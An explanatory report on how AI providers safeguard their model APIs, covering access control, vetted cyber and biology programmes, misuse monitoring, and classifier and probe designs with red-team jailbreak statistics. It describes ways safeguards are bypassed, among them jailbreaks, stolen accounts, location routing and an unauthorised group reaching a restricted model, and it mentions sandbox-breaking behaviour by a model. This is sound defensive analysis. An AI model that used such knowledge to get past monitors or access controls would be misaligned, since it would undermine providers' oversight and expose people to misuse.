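# The safety systems beneath AI model APIs: access control, misuse monitoring and the duties of companies that build on them

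## What stands between an application and the model?

Most companies that offer AI features rent the use of a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google instead of running their own. The provider keeps the model on its own servers, and its customers' software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange data and instructions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs* (2023) gives the example of a marketing application that asks an AI tool to translate advertising copy. In October 2025, OpenAI said that 4 million developers had built with its models and that its API handled 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, according to the live notes that Willison (2025) took at the company's developer conference.

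The provider is the company that hosts the model and sells access to it through an API. The customer is the company or developer that builds an application on that API, and the end user is the person who uses the application. Sometimes a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft sells the provider's model through its own platform. The customer must follow the provider's usage policy, which sets rules on what people may do with its models. The provider enforces these rules with a series of safeguards, meaning any measures meant to stop a model from causing harm or people from using it to cause harm.

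### The path of one request

OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* (March 2023) describes Q-Chat, a tutor that the study platform Quizlet built on the GPT-3.5 API. In a hypothetical homework-help application of this kind, a student asks how a virus gets into a human cell. The application adds its own instructions, such as to stick to schoolwork, and sends the combined text to the provider.

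The request carries an API key, a secret string that ties it to the homework company's account. The provider's servers check that the key is valid, that the account has access to the requested model and that it is within its rate limit. These checks identify the company but not the student. The company can help the provider distinguish between students by adding a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable, pseudonymous label for each end user, such as a scrambled form of their email address. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers for products with individual users but does not require them, so a provider may be unable to tell apart thousands of students using the same account.

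Next, a classifier screens the request. A classifier is an automated system, usually a smaller AI model, that judges whether a request or answer is harmful. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of its own model, Claude, and can run several at once, each on one kind of harm, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 into risk thresholds, according to its documentation of its safety checks. The question about viruses should pass, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns customers that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger its biology category. If a classifier blocked the question, that would be a false positive, which is when a safeguard flags or blocks a harmless request. The homework application would then receive a normal response marked as a refusal, with the category named, and could have the API try another Claude model.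 A classifier at this point works from the text of the request and has no independent evidence of who typed it or why.

If the request passes, it reaches the model, which may still decline. Providers train their models to refuse some requests and, increasingly, to give a safe answer where a flat refusal would be unhelpful. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers. It reported that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training for refusals, and that the approach especially suits questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. The model works from the conversation and the application's instructions, and receives nothing from the student's other conversations unless the application sends it. A refusal by the model comes back as ordinary text, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains, so the homework company's software has no special code to identify it.

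Trained refusals can fail against a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, which is one reason to check the answer too. Most chat applications stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model produces it, and classifiers can check the text as it streams. Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway, and the customer should then discard the fragment. If OpenAI suspects a user of violating its policies, it may delay the stream until extra checks finish, and it suggests that customers show a loading spinner in the meantime. These checks cover what the model has written so far, but not how the reader will use it.

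The exchange then goes into a log. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it is reasonably necessary to protect the service or other people. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Some customers get zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. A log can include only data that passed through the API, so it omits anything that stayed inside the homework application, such as the student's login history or a teacher's complaint.

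Later analysis examines many requests together. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for account-level problems, such as an automated influence operation whose messages look innocent one at a time. It also compares spikes in an account's activity with typical usage. This analysis can reveal a pattern across requests, but only after the model has answered them.

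The last step is enforcement. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. Where the customer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can block one student without blocking the others, but it cannot currently unblock an identifier, even one blocked by mistake. A new identifier doesn't show that it belongs to someone already blocked, so OpenAI asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

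The checks still apply when a customer buys the model through a cloud company. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for hosted models, includes a sample response that shows a request to Claude blocked under Anthropic's usage policy. Microsoft runs its own classifiers on prompts to and answers from the OpenAI models it sells, and looks for recurring misuse.

### Why the provider keeps the model

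All of these safeguards except the model's own training depend on requests passing through computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine needs no key and leaves no log with the developer. They can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests.

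*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the hosted arrangement and gave it its fullest early defence. Shevlane starts from the observation that a model is both information and a working tool. He argues that developers struggle to limit misuse by withholding information, because anyone who knows enough to use the software can use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text until they found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use of the model. Published information is also easy to pass on and impossible to take back.

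Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop a user from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the rules. Use controls do little if the user can simply retrain the model to remove them. Hosting the model helps with both kinds of control, because the user has no copy to alter and the developer can write rules into the terms of access instead of trying to build every distinction into the model. For example, to prevent a model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could vet users and turn away those who want it for that purpose, rather than remove medicine from the training data. The developer can also monitor compliance, limit the number of queries, and withdraw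 a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

One objection is that this lets a few companies decide who can use a powerful technology that they also have a commercial interest in selling. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing the weights would not share out this power, because it would let everyone use a model as they like without giving anyone a say in how others use it. The weak would not necessarily gain most from publication either, since an employee cannot use an AI surveillance system on the boss. This is a good reply to the idea that open release automatically spreads power. It is a weaker justification for leaving the decisions with providers in the meantime, because hosting a model does not create outside rules, and somebody still has to make them.

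The more practical limit is that the controls cover only the provider's own model. Shevlane noted that if others can easily reproduce a system, they can share it without the controls. An independently built open-weight model of similar ability has much the same effect. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its general capability index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

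The gap looks wider on some measures. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are harder for developers to train on.

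Someone who can download a model may still be unable to run it. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and that a setup listed by Mozilla requires 64 or more specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used. The hardware requirements are a real obstacle for someone working alone at home, but a smaller one for anyone who can rent the hardware or buy access from a company that hosts open models.

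A provider's controls mostly delay misuse, and the length of the delay depends on the harm. If an open model can already give the same help, refusing a request stops mainly casual users, because determined ones will go elsewhere. A few months' delay may be enough for defenders to prepare when only the newest closed models can help.

### From reviewing applications to monitoring traffic

Before it had automated layers, OpenAI approved applications case by case. It opened its API as a private beta in June 2020 to sell access to the GPT-3 models. OpenAI said it did not publish the models because the API would bring in money, the models were too large for most companies to run, and it could adjust access through an API if people found harmful uses. Its reviewers asked how open-ended an application was, who would use it and what the developer would do about misuse. They preferred narrow applications.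 Shevlane cites OpenAI's guidance from the time, under which an open-ended chatbot was unwelcome but one that answered only mathematics questions would probably be acceptable.

OpenAI's review form asked for a short video of the application at work, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. It also asked for the length limits on inputs and outputs and the developer's plans for reducing risk. OpenAI typically answered within two business days. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), and OpenAI still reviewed every one before it went into production. It had also added a content filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. It set the filter cautiously and accepted more false positives as a result.

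Users could still misuse an application after it was approved. In April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game by the startup Latitude, were using the game to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI had required most customers to use its filters, but not Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Latitude rushed out its own filter, and players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning. In a later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude admits that its automated system wrongly banned some players, sometimes over text the model had written. Latitude also says that OpenAI gave it very little time and that it feared a shutdown.

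OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in November 2021, crediting better safeguards, but it still reviewed applications before launch (OpenAI, 2021). The following March, its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) looked back on two years of operation. OpenAI had prepared for disinformation campaigns and, with its code-writing model Codex, for malware. It reported stopping hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of outputs early on, because earlier influence operations involved people writing long misleading articles, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. This is OpenAI's own account and it gives no rate of misuse, but the company had little reason to invent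 a failed safeguard.

OpenAI removed its review of apps before launch in two steps. From 25 October 2022 developers could launch as soon as they had submitted a simplified form, without waiting for approval, according to a changelog entry quoted in *New Open AI App Review Process*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. They still had to follow the rules and send an ID for each end user. (OpenAI's current safety identifiers serve the same purpose but are optional.) In March 2023 OpenAI ended the review completely. A spokesperson explained in TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process" and that monitoring had significantly improved. TechCrunch pointed out that automation would also let OpenAI take on more customers when it was under pressure to make a profit.

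Both explanations are plausible and compatible. Reviewers could hardly have kept up with millions of developers, and AI Dungeon had already shown that a reviewer who approves an application cannot foresee what its users will type. But a reviewer could reject a bad idea before anyone used it, whereas monitoring can begin only once requests arrive.

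## Who may use which model, and how is that checked?

OpenAI stopped vetting ordinary applications in March 2023. Since then, it and Anthropic have brought back advance review for their most capable models, and this time they mainly vet the person or organisation that wants access. Most developers never go through this review, because ordinary access has few requirements.

### Ordinary access

An API key proves only that the sender has the key. The provider's server treats a developer and a thief with a copy of the developer's key alike, so the provider can learn no more about the sender from the key than from the account it belongs to. To open an account, a developer typically gives an email address and a payment method. If that is a card, the bank that issued it has probably checked the holder's identity, and the provider relies on that check without seeing it. To hide their identity, a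 dishonest customer would need somebody else's card or one that reveals little about its holder.

Providers also restrict which countries they serve. They can compare the billing country with the network address that requests come from, but a customer can route traffic through a permitted country or buy through a middleman there. Anthropic can ban accounts that try to connect from unsupported locations, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Location also doesn't reliably indicate citizenship. Anthropic did not check nationality in June 2026, which was part of the reason it suspended its two most capable models that month.

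Spending and rate limits control how much a customer can use a model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a reference page for developers, describes caps on requests and tokens within a given period that depend on the customer's usage tier. To get round them, someone would have to build up a payment history or spread the work over many accounts. The limits do little to stop someone who needs only one answer, though they slow down anyone who needs thousands.

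The next step is to check identity against a document. Anthropic asks for a government ID and sometimes a live selfie, which are checked by Persona, an identity verification company. Applicants must show the physical document, not a photocopy. Organisations also give their legal name, address and business registration number. An impostor would need a convincing forgery or a real person willing to show their own face and passport. But a passport is poor evidence of someone's occupation and no evidence of their intentions, so for security and biology work the providers run verified access programmes, which give vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted.

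### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's security programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They may need to write a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

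According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced the tiers in August, Blue removes the system-level screening that blocks some security requests but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. On an internal test of advanced requests, including developing exploit chains, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, while the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. When the prompt asked for a tool to get past the password store on a Mac, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied and GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue.

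This test is weak evidence of how much Blue helps an ordinary security team, because OpenAI wrote and ran it and it covers work that Blue isn't meant for. But it does show that removing the outer screening can change very little when the model's own refusals stay in place.

Blue also does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI's current overview of the programme lists fewer refusals under Blue for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but standard safeguards for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. A defender with Blue who wants fewer refusals must therefore use an older model, whereas Red reduces refusals on all five.

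An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They must also secure their account with a physical key, a small sign-in device that nobody can copy over the internet. OpenAI switches off password sign-in and ordinary email recovery for these accounts. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation instead fills in an intake form, then Persona verifies the business and OpenAI separately checks eligibility and suitability. Red requires separate approval, and the organisation must make its staff use single sign-on, a central login that the employer controls. A large contract doesn't guarantee access to either tier.

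OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* ties a Blue approval to a particular person or service, organisation or workspace, project, model and product, so it does not cover a whole company. Approval does not take effect automatically. For API use, an owner of the organisation must switch on Daybreak for a named project, and on some newer models the software must also request it in each call. A key leaked from another project in the same company remains under the standard safeguards.

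Even a Red organisation needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging whether a model's abilities could cause severe harm. By default, API access to the model also requires an allowlist, a list of network addresses from which OpenAI will accept requests, so a stolen API key would work only from inside the approved network.

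The most important restriction on companies that build on the API is that they can't pass this access on to others. OpenAI forbids using Daybreak in customer-facing applications or for outside users. A company that sells security services has to go through a partner scheme. In the managed-service version, described in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, the company's trained staff operate the model and the client gets the results.

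### From Glasswing to Anthropic's three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of serious and previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided against general release and at first limited access to chosen organisations. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

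In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that by August new members had to protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements, and that Anthropic was working with US government partners on the expansion.

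Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards. If a classifier blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead (a "fallback"). Claude Mythos is for vetted users and lacks some of those safeguards. Most security teams now reach it through the Cyber Verification Program. The program once offered a single level of access to less capable models, but Anthropic rebuilt it in October with three tiers. Glasswing's members move into the highest tier.

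Defense Access, the lowest tier, is open to organisations and to individuals such as independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. It covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Applicants verify their identity or business and describe their security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a target of two days for a decision.

Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and exploit writing. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each, and Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks. It looks for evidence that others can confirm. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and either a recent piece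 of redacted client work or a reference. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

A criminal who wanted to pass as a testing firm would have to set up a company, wait a year, and either recruit qualified people or steal their identities. That would deter most criminals, but a state intelligence service could probably do it.

Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government and allows up to 25 users. The applicant must list the work it can't do in the tier below. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify.

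Anthropic takes the applicant's word for some of the security conditions. For example, an organisation applying for Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices. Anthropic enforces other conditions in software. If a company exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. The console also requires Red Team and Specialized workspaces to turn off API keys, so their software has to sign in with short-lived credentials. The same requirement applies to Defense Access workspaces from 15 December 2026.

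No tier removes every restriction. Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and election interference, along with any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns approved users that its classifiers may block permitted work.

Cloud companies cannot admit their own customers to these programmes either. To be admitted, a customer that buys Claude through Google's Agent Platform must link its project to Anthropic's verification portal, accept an extra safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic. OpenAI likewise decides who gets Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock.

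### Biology

Vetting for biology relies more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations, and gives them its general models for work such as vaccine development, genomics and public health. Applicants must show that they belong to the organisation and have authority to act for it. The research must also fit the institution's mission, which would rule out a marketing agency asking the same questions as a university laboratory that studies viruses.

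Much of the agreement concerns people already inside the institution. It refers to channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, and it must cover the cost of third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms. These conditions make sense for biology, where a disgruntled employee of a real laboratory already has the equipment and training, and so may be more dangerous than an impostor.

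OpenAI requires a separate application for access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model. *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an earlier description of OpenAI's biology access, gives an idea of what approval allows: more detailed answers in areas with both beneficial and harmful uses, while answers associated with weaponisation stay blocked.

Anthropic has moved more slowly here than in cybersecurity. When it released Fable 5 in June, it routed most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model and planned to give a few researchers access to a version without those safeguards. By August, it had enrolled the first participants, but everyone else doing professional biology still had to use its Opus models. In early September, its Life Sciences Verification Program was open only to invited US organisations, according to the trade publication R&D World. Researchers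 can now apply for the program, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists it as the route to that model's advanced biology capabilities.

Approval for cybersecurity work does not cover other fields. For example, a drug company's security team can pass the Cyber Verification Program and still have its biology requests blocked.

The programmes compare as follows at the start of December 2026.

| Programme | Who can join | Main checks and controls | What members get |
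|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and hardware key for individuals; business verification for organisations | Fewer security refusals on some general models, but not the newest |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Separate approval; single sign-on | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on newer general models |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | Approval for this model; address allowlist for the API by default | The security model that OpenAI rates Critical |
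| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Affiliation, research purpose, insider-risk controls | General models for approved biology work |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business verification; description of work | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for defensive work |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of a testing record; stricter account security | The same models for authorised attacks and exploit writing |
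| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users; Glasswing members | In-depth review with the US government | The same models for testing critical systems |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science researchers | Vetting by Anthropic; developed with the US government | Mythos for advanced biology work |

### Why vet the person?

Much of the work in security and biology is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm depending on who does it. A bank's security tester and a thief may ask the same question, word for word, about whether a flaw in the bank's login page will let them in. However well a classifier reads the text, it can't tell the two apart, so it must either block the tester or help the thief. Anthropic made this argument when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying that queries that help security professionals and biologists could be dangerous if malicious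 actors could make them too.

In an account from AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher describes how Claude blocked their work one morning. Anthropic approved the researcher for its cyber programme that afternoon, after receiving information about them.

The argument is sound but limited, because vetting uses identity as a proxy for intention. It keeps out people who can't or won't give a real name, and makes the rest easier to trace, but it can't stop an approved tester from attacking a client. OpenAI acknowledges this on its application form for organisations, where it says that the identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards.

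The checks also fail in more ordinary ways. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after it found a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to apply again without promising to readmit them. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant who fails may never find out why.

### Who gets left out

Independent researchers can join the lower tiers but usually not the upper ones. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals. It now takes applications for Red only from organisations, though it says some individuals may have access as an exception. Anthropic's upper tiers are also for organisations. The providers say most defenders don't need the upper tiers, which is probably true for reviewing code or sorting through alerts. That argument is less convincing for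 someone who finds serious flaws alone and has to write an exploit to prove that they matter.

Researchers outside the United States face barriers that better documentation may not remove. Daybreak isn't available in every region. In October, Anthropic listed the reasons its *Cyber Verification Program* might reject an organisation, including the organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the model's capabilities or forces the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

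These risks are real, because if a government can order a local company to share its access, even an honest company may have to hand it over. But this means that an honest researcher can be turned down because of where they live. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more organisations at home and abroad, and Glasswing's members in more than fifteen countries are some evidence of that. Still, the US government takes part in reviewing the top tier, which gives foreign applicants a reason to doubt that they compete on equal terms.

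Large firms also had a head start. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has created a new centre of power. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products, while smaller rivals had to wait.

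Anthropic has responded by widening access and cutting the price. Participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out, whereas Mythos 5.2 starts at $8, the same as Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, large customers outside the cyber programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool. This gives them some of the model's defensive value without open-ended access.

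It also makes Anthropic a competitor of some of the firms it vets. In October, companies could not yet apply to build customer-facing security products with their special access. They can now, at the Defense level, if their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output and the companies accept data retention. Products that let customers prompt the model are still ineligible, for the good safety reason that an open prompt box would give unvetted people access to the restricted model. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from this rule, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind. Letting such a body decide admissions would answer the objection better than lower prices do.

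### Identity data and stolen accounts

Applicants must provide personal information to get access, which may include a passport and a picture of their face. An organisation applying for Red Team Access also names its testing team and the team's lead. By default, members of Anthropic's programme must also let the company keep their prompts and answers so that it can look for misuse. According to Blockport, Anthropic says it doesn't use the identity data to train its models. A larger worry is that a file of security professionals, their documents and their employers would be very useful to a spy. If a provider uses an outside verifier, it needn't run the check itself, but applicants have to trust another company.

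Tiered access gives thieves more reason to steal accounts. Before tiers existed, a stolen account gave the thief roughly what anyone could buy, but a stolen Daybreak Red or Mythos account provides a model that will help with attacks, under the name of a trusted organisation. Even limiting access to a few users may not keep others out. According to a headline carried by VKTR, an unauthorised group got into Anthropic's restricted model within days of its launch.

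Providers counter credential theft with hardware keys, address allowlists and short-lived credentials. These work well against a thief who has only copied a password or key. They are much less effective if the thief controls an approved employee's computer while that employee is signed in, because the requests then come from an approved account, device and address.

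## How are requests and answers screened as they pass?

Vetting happens when someone applies for access, so it reveals little about any request they send later. Providers therefore also screen the content of requests and answers while the model is running.

Anthropic says its classifiers must process trillions of tokens while adding little computation and rarely interfering with harmless use. Many of the design changes since 2025 have been attempts to get the same protection with less computation.

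### Turning written rules into a classifier

A provider starts by writing down what the classifier should catch. Anthropic has published the policy behind the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5. The policy sorts requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water plant, helps attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of it.
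- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, is dangerous but also part of a professional tester's daily work. Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit it to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, mostly helps defenders. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging or analysing logs, should pass.

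Some of these boundaries depend on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find only the software flaws that other widely available models can also find. As those models improve, the classifier may need to allow requests that it should block today.

The next step is to turn the policy into training examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution" that defined harmful and permitted categories of content, and used it to generate large numbers of synthetic examples. They varied the examples so that the classifier would recognise harmful content in different forms. They also used large pools of harmless requests and answers to limit false positives. If a new threat appears, researchers can revise the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real attackers to supply them.

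However, invented examples may not resemble what people type. The researchers who built the next version of the system suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

A provider can also skip the special training and give a general model the policy each time it judges something. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that work this way. The provider can then change the rules just by editing the policy. But reasoning through a policy is slow and takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI says a classifier trained for the purpose may perform better on more complex risks.

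### From a score to a decision

A classifier typically scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system acts when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the provider. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless requests.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind set the threshold for a system that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the value that gave the lowest weighted total of errors on a set of validation examples. Wrongly flagging an ordinary request had a weight of 50, missing an attack 5, and wrongly flagging a harmless security question that looked like an attack 2.

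One reason to treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a missed attack is that attacks are very rare. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will produce about 500 false alarms for each attack.

### Why check the answer as well as the request?

The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier checked the text as it streamed, without access to the request. It could catch jailbreaks that the request classifier missed, because an attacker can disguise a harmful request but the answer must still contain the harmful information to be useful. The request classifier could also catch attempts to evade the answer classifier.

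The system added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on its successor. The paper also reports that some answers looked innocent by themselves and were recognisably harmful only when read with the request.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then keeps checking the answer together with the request as the model writes. To compare it with the older design, Anthropic paid outside testers to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

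Testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the older design because it used a larger model to check answers.

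### Two-stage screening

Most traffic is plainly harmless, so a provider can save money by running a small classifier on everything and a larger one only on the exchanges the small one flags. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal.

In the version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the small classifier was about a third of the size of the large one and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier and was about as hard to break. Only part of the saving came from having two stages, because the large classifier was also newer and more efficient, and by itself used about a third as much compute as the exchange classifier.

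OpenAI also screens in two stages, but its first stage looks for a topic. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a fast classifier that decides, for example, whether a conversation relates to biology. A biology student's conversation will therefore often go to the second stage, where a slower model judges whether it is harmful. OpenAI sometimes runs this second check in the background so users don't have to wait. OpenAI can still intervene if the check finds something unsafe, but by then the user may have read part of the answer.

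### Probes that read the model's activations

Even a small separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again. A probe avoids most of this work by reusing the main model's calculations. As the model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text. A probe is a very small classifier trained on these activations.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It estimates the probability of harm as σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe for one open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would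 need about 8 billion.

The probe must score every point in the answer, but its training examples have only one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless in the harmful conversation, and would push its score towards 50%. Anthropic's method gives most weight to the points with the highest harm scores, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a penalty. The method also averages scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word doesn't cut off a harmless answer.

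Anthropic's final system runs a probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. It then combines their scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. For example, the probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests.

The table compares the four designs in Anthropic's tests. The cost column counts the older design's added computing cost as 100.

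| Design | Added computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

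The fall in cost is large and convincing, but most of the reduction in refusals came before the new designs. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 2025 system's 0.38%, although its later rebuild of the original design had already lowered the rate to 0.073%.

There is also little evidence that the final system is harder to break than the two-stage one. If the two were equally strong, testers would be expected to find fewer than two high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and they found one. The tests differed in other ways, including which Claude model the classifiers protected.

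Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini check only requests. Kramár and colleagues found that a basic probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The probe they selected, which takes the highest score from any short stretch of text, missed 3%.

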